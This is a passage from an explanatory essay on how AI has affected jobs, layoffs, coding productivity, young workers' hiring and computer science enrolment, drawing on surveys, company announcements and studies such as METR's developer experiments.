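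In 2025, 32% of executives surveyed by McKinsey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The share expecting cuts over the following year then rose to 39%.

It is also unclear whether the cuts paid off. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey of 350 executives by the consultancy Gartner, in which 80% reported cutting staff but the cuts did not correlate with returns. A business researcher writing in Fortune (2026) in August explains this by arguing that layoffs make the remaining employees hostile to AI, and that their attitude to it is one of the best predictors of whether a firm gains anything from using it. Companies in trouble may also cut more jobs and earn lower returns for reasons unrelated to AI, so the lack of correlation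 doesn't prove that the cuts were useless.

None of these surveys seems to have asked about AGI. Davenport and Srinivasan finished theirs before Sequoia Capital's essay, the *Nature* article and Huang's first declaration, so those declarations can't have caused the cuts counted in that survey. The executives were acting on an expectation, but a manager who expects a chatbot to answer half the customers' questions has a reason to stop hiring without believing that AGI is near.

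### Klarna, Salesforce and Block

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped most hiring in late 2023. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, and that this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

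Klarna's reversal was real but small, though many people took it as proof that the AI had failed. In November 2025 the company said its assistant did the work of 853 agents, and its total staff had fallen to about 2,900 from more than 5,500 in 2022. Klarna said it had cut jobs because of work the assistant was already doing. It also sold shares to the public in September 2025, so it had an interest in appearing to use AI well.

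Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in December 2024 that it would add no software engineers in 2025, because AI had made its engineering teams more than 30% more productive. The announcement also advertised Salesforce's own AI agents, which it had begun selling a few months earlier. The hiring freeze doesn't confirm the 30% figure, because a company whose growth is slowing might freeze hiring anyway. In September 2025 Benioff said that Salesforce had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of agents.

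Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, went furthest, cutting more than 4,000 jobs, about 40% of its workforce, in February 2026 and giving AI as the reason. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *CFOs Quietly Admit AI Layoffs Will Be 9x Higher This Year* (2026). But Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so the cut also reversed some of its pandemic hiring. Its share price rose sharply afterwards, which gave other executives a reason to offer the same explanation for layoffs whether or not their own AI was ready.

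Klarna could cite two million conversations and Salesforce could cite a productivity figure it had calculated itself, but Block relied mostly on a view of how the tools would develop. Dorsey's prediction could also be partly self-fulfilling. If enough directors believe that a modern company needs 40% fewer people, they will ask their managers why they still employ so many, much as membrane researchers asked what Shell was planning.

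### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed in September, and in October Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. The forecast was roughly right if Amodei meant Anthropic's code, but wrong if he meant everyone's, as most people understood him to.

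Researchers outside the AI companies have measured how much code AI writes in some settings. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on over 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of such functions in the United States, but their data predate the agents of 2026. METR noted in February 2026 that one product, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. At one software company that gave researchers access to its records, AI's share of code changes reached about 90% in April 2026, thirteen months after Amodei spoke.

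Even if AI wrote 90% of code, that share would be a poor measure of how much of a programmer's work it does. A secretary who takes dictation types all of her employer's letters, but the employer still decides what they say. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6% when it was writing more than a quarter of the functions. Some people repeated the forecast when talking about who would lose their jobs, though it was only about who types the code.

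### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

In early 2025, METR directly tested AI's effect on speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. They estimated how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. Because the jobs were defined before the coin flip, writing a longer program or splitting the work into smaller pieces didn't count as extra output. When they could use AI, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

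The table applies the results to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI had slowed the developers down, but they believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. If an executive had asked them whether the tools were worth buying, they would have mistakenly said yes.

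The slowdown was less certain than the headlines suggested. METR's confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been tiny. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards that the developers already knew well, which limited how much the AI could help. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They also warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or later models.

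METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than it measured.

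By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some jobs to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five jobs that AI speeds up, the experiment measures a saving of 14%.

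Other developers submitted jobs but left some of the ones they had to do without AI unfinished, and one developer finished none of those. Those who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any single job had taken. METR called the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup and is redesigning the study.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that few programmers still use in late 2026. The finding that the 16 developers misjudged their own speed may be less dated, since nobody has shown that developers in 2026 can judge theirs any better. METR turned to a survey in the spring, asking separately about gains in speed and in the value of the work, and METR (2026) warned in May that people have difficulty answering such questions accurately.

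### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, without naming the company. Because the email set a numerical expectation with a deadline, the study helps to separate the effect of an announcement from the effect of the tools.

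Output barely changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

The whole increase can't be attributed to AI, because other things changed at the company over the same months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate from this comparison is 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true figure remains uncertain.

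Engineers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes, but a subtle fault can take longer than a few months to appear.

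The gains were also much larger in newer parts of the code (44%) than in parts from before 2022 (12%). This fits METR's first experiment, in which AI did not speed up programmers working on large, old projects they knew well.

The email set off a wave of adoption, but the company also paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged people to experiment. An employer who sent the same email without providing the tools would probably have seen very little adoption.

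### From lines of code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that anybody uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows a developer's output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

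| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Someone who measured commits would announce a 180% gain, and someone who measured releases would announce 30%, from the same developers. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If code and human effort count equally at some stage, the model gives

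output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the supply of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. (An elasticity of 0.25 produces the exponent of −3.) Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and even an infinite supply of code would add hardly anything more, because people would still have to do their part. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind.

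Demirer and colleagues also examined Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out the software that companies write for themselves, where an agent could save a lot of money without anyone publishing an app.

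*So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) points out that looking for a surplus of software assumes the world wants more of it. If a firm needs one payroll program, cheaper code may lead it to spend less on programmers instead of releasing a second program. The productivity gains would then show up in employment.

### Young workers

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025) reports. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of such a loss in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI, but a growing gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

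*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) describes the gap in more detail. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

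Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records do. But the gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, which supports AI as an explanation. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the explanation that Google economists gave for the original 2025 result, according to Fortune (2026).

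Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of UCLA reached a more reassuring result with government survey data. Their paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike in June, July and August 2026, and didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. A Greek account of the study, Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, puts graduate unemployment for the summer at 7.3%, higher than the year before but within the usual range.

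Both results can be true. Suppose 20 of a year's 100 graduates would normally become programmers. If employers hire only 16 and the other four find work in shops, the number of new young programmers falls by 20% and unemployment doesn't change. Neither Amodei's warning nor a headline about unemployment describes those four people's loss well.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. NPR interviewed economists on both sides for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, published by KERA News and OPB in August 2026. David Deming of Harvard told NPR that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT existed, and that he suspects remote work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Fairlie and Wu also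 found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found remains after they account for remote work. The decline's early start also doesn't explain why that gap grew from 15% to 19% in the past year.

Another economist in the NPR report, Anders Humlum, cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the biggest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply replaces beginners, but fast-growing firms can afford both more software and more staff, so the spending may not have caused the hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests the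 job market is weak for young people in general, though AI could also be having an effect in particular jobs.

Payroll records can't show why an employer didn't hire someone. A manager may leave a junior post empty because an agent already does the work, or because she expects one to do it next year and doesn't want to train someone she won't need. Davenport and Srinivasan's 29% suggests that decisions based on expectation are common. Expectation may be an especially likely explanation for 2023, when the available tools could complete a line of code but couldn't do a junior programmer's job. By 2026 the tools could do much more of that job, so work already done by agents probably explains a larger share of the empty posts than it did in 2023.

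### Students

First-year students choose a subject with a job market about four years away in mind, so enrolment always depends on expectations. At the University of California, computer science enrolment fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, the first decline there since the dot-com crash. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of responding departments reported a fall in undergraduate computing enrolment.

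Fear of AI is one obvious explanation. Huang had told a conference in Dubai in February 2024 that the industry's job was to make computers so easy to use "that nobody has to program", roughly the promise made for The Last One in 1981. KERA News reported a survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, and younger students presumably hear this from them.

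But the students who entered the University of California in autumn 2024 had to apply by the end of November 2023, before Huang's remark, Devin, and most of the declarations of AGI. Technology companies had just laid off hundreds of thousands of people, many of them hired during the pandemic. Computer science also lost students after the crash of 2000, when no one was blaming AI, so a bad job market can cause such a decline by itself.

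Some students have also moved to neighbouring subjects. The San Diego campus, which had introduced a degree in AI, was the exception to the University of California's decline. A student who leaves computer science for an AI degree expects more from AI but is hardly giving up on software. Enrolment figures that count only computer science would not distinguish this student from one who switched to nursing.

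Comparing enrolment across many subjects is one way to separate the explanations. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rate each college major's exposure to AI, based on the jobs its graduates usually took before the technology spread. They use the ratings to study employment after graduation, but they could also be applied to enrolment. If fear of AI were driving students away, other highly exposed subjects should be losing them too, including subjects whose graduates rarely work for technology companies.

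Students who avoid programming because of AI may also change the job market they are trying to predict. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman described a cycle among American engineers, in which high salaries attracted students, they all graduated about four years later, salaries fell, and the next students stayed away. Anyone who starts a computer science degree now will probably face fewer competitors in 2030. That will help them if the expectation about AI is wrong, or if companies still need people to review the code that AI agents write.
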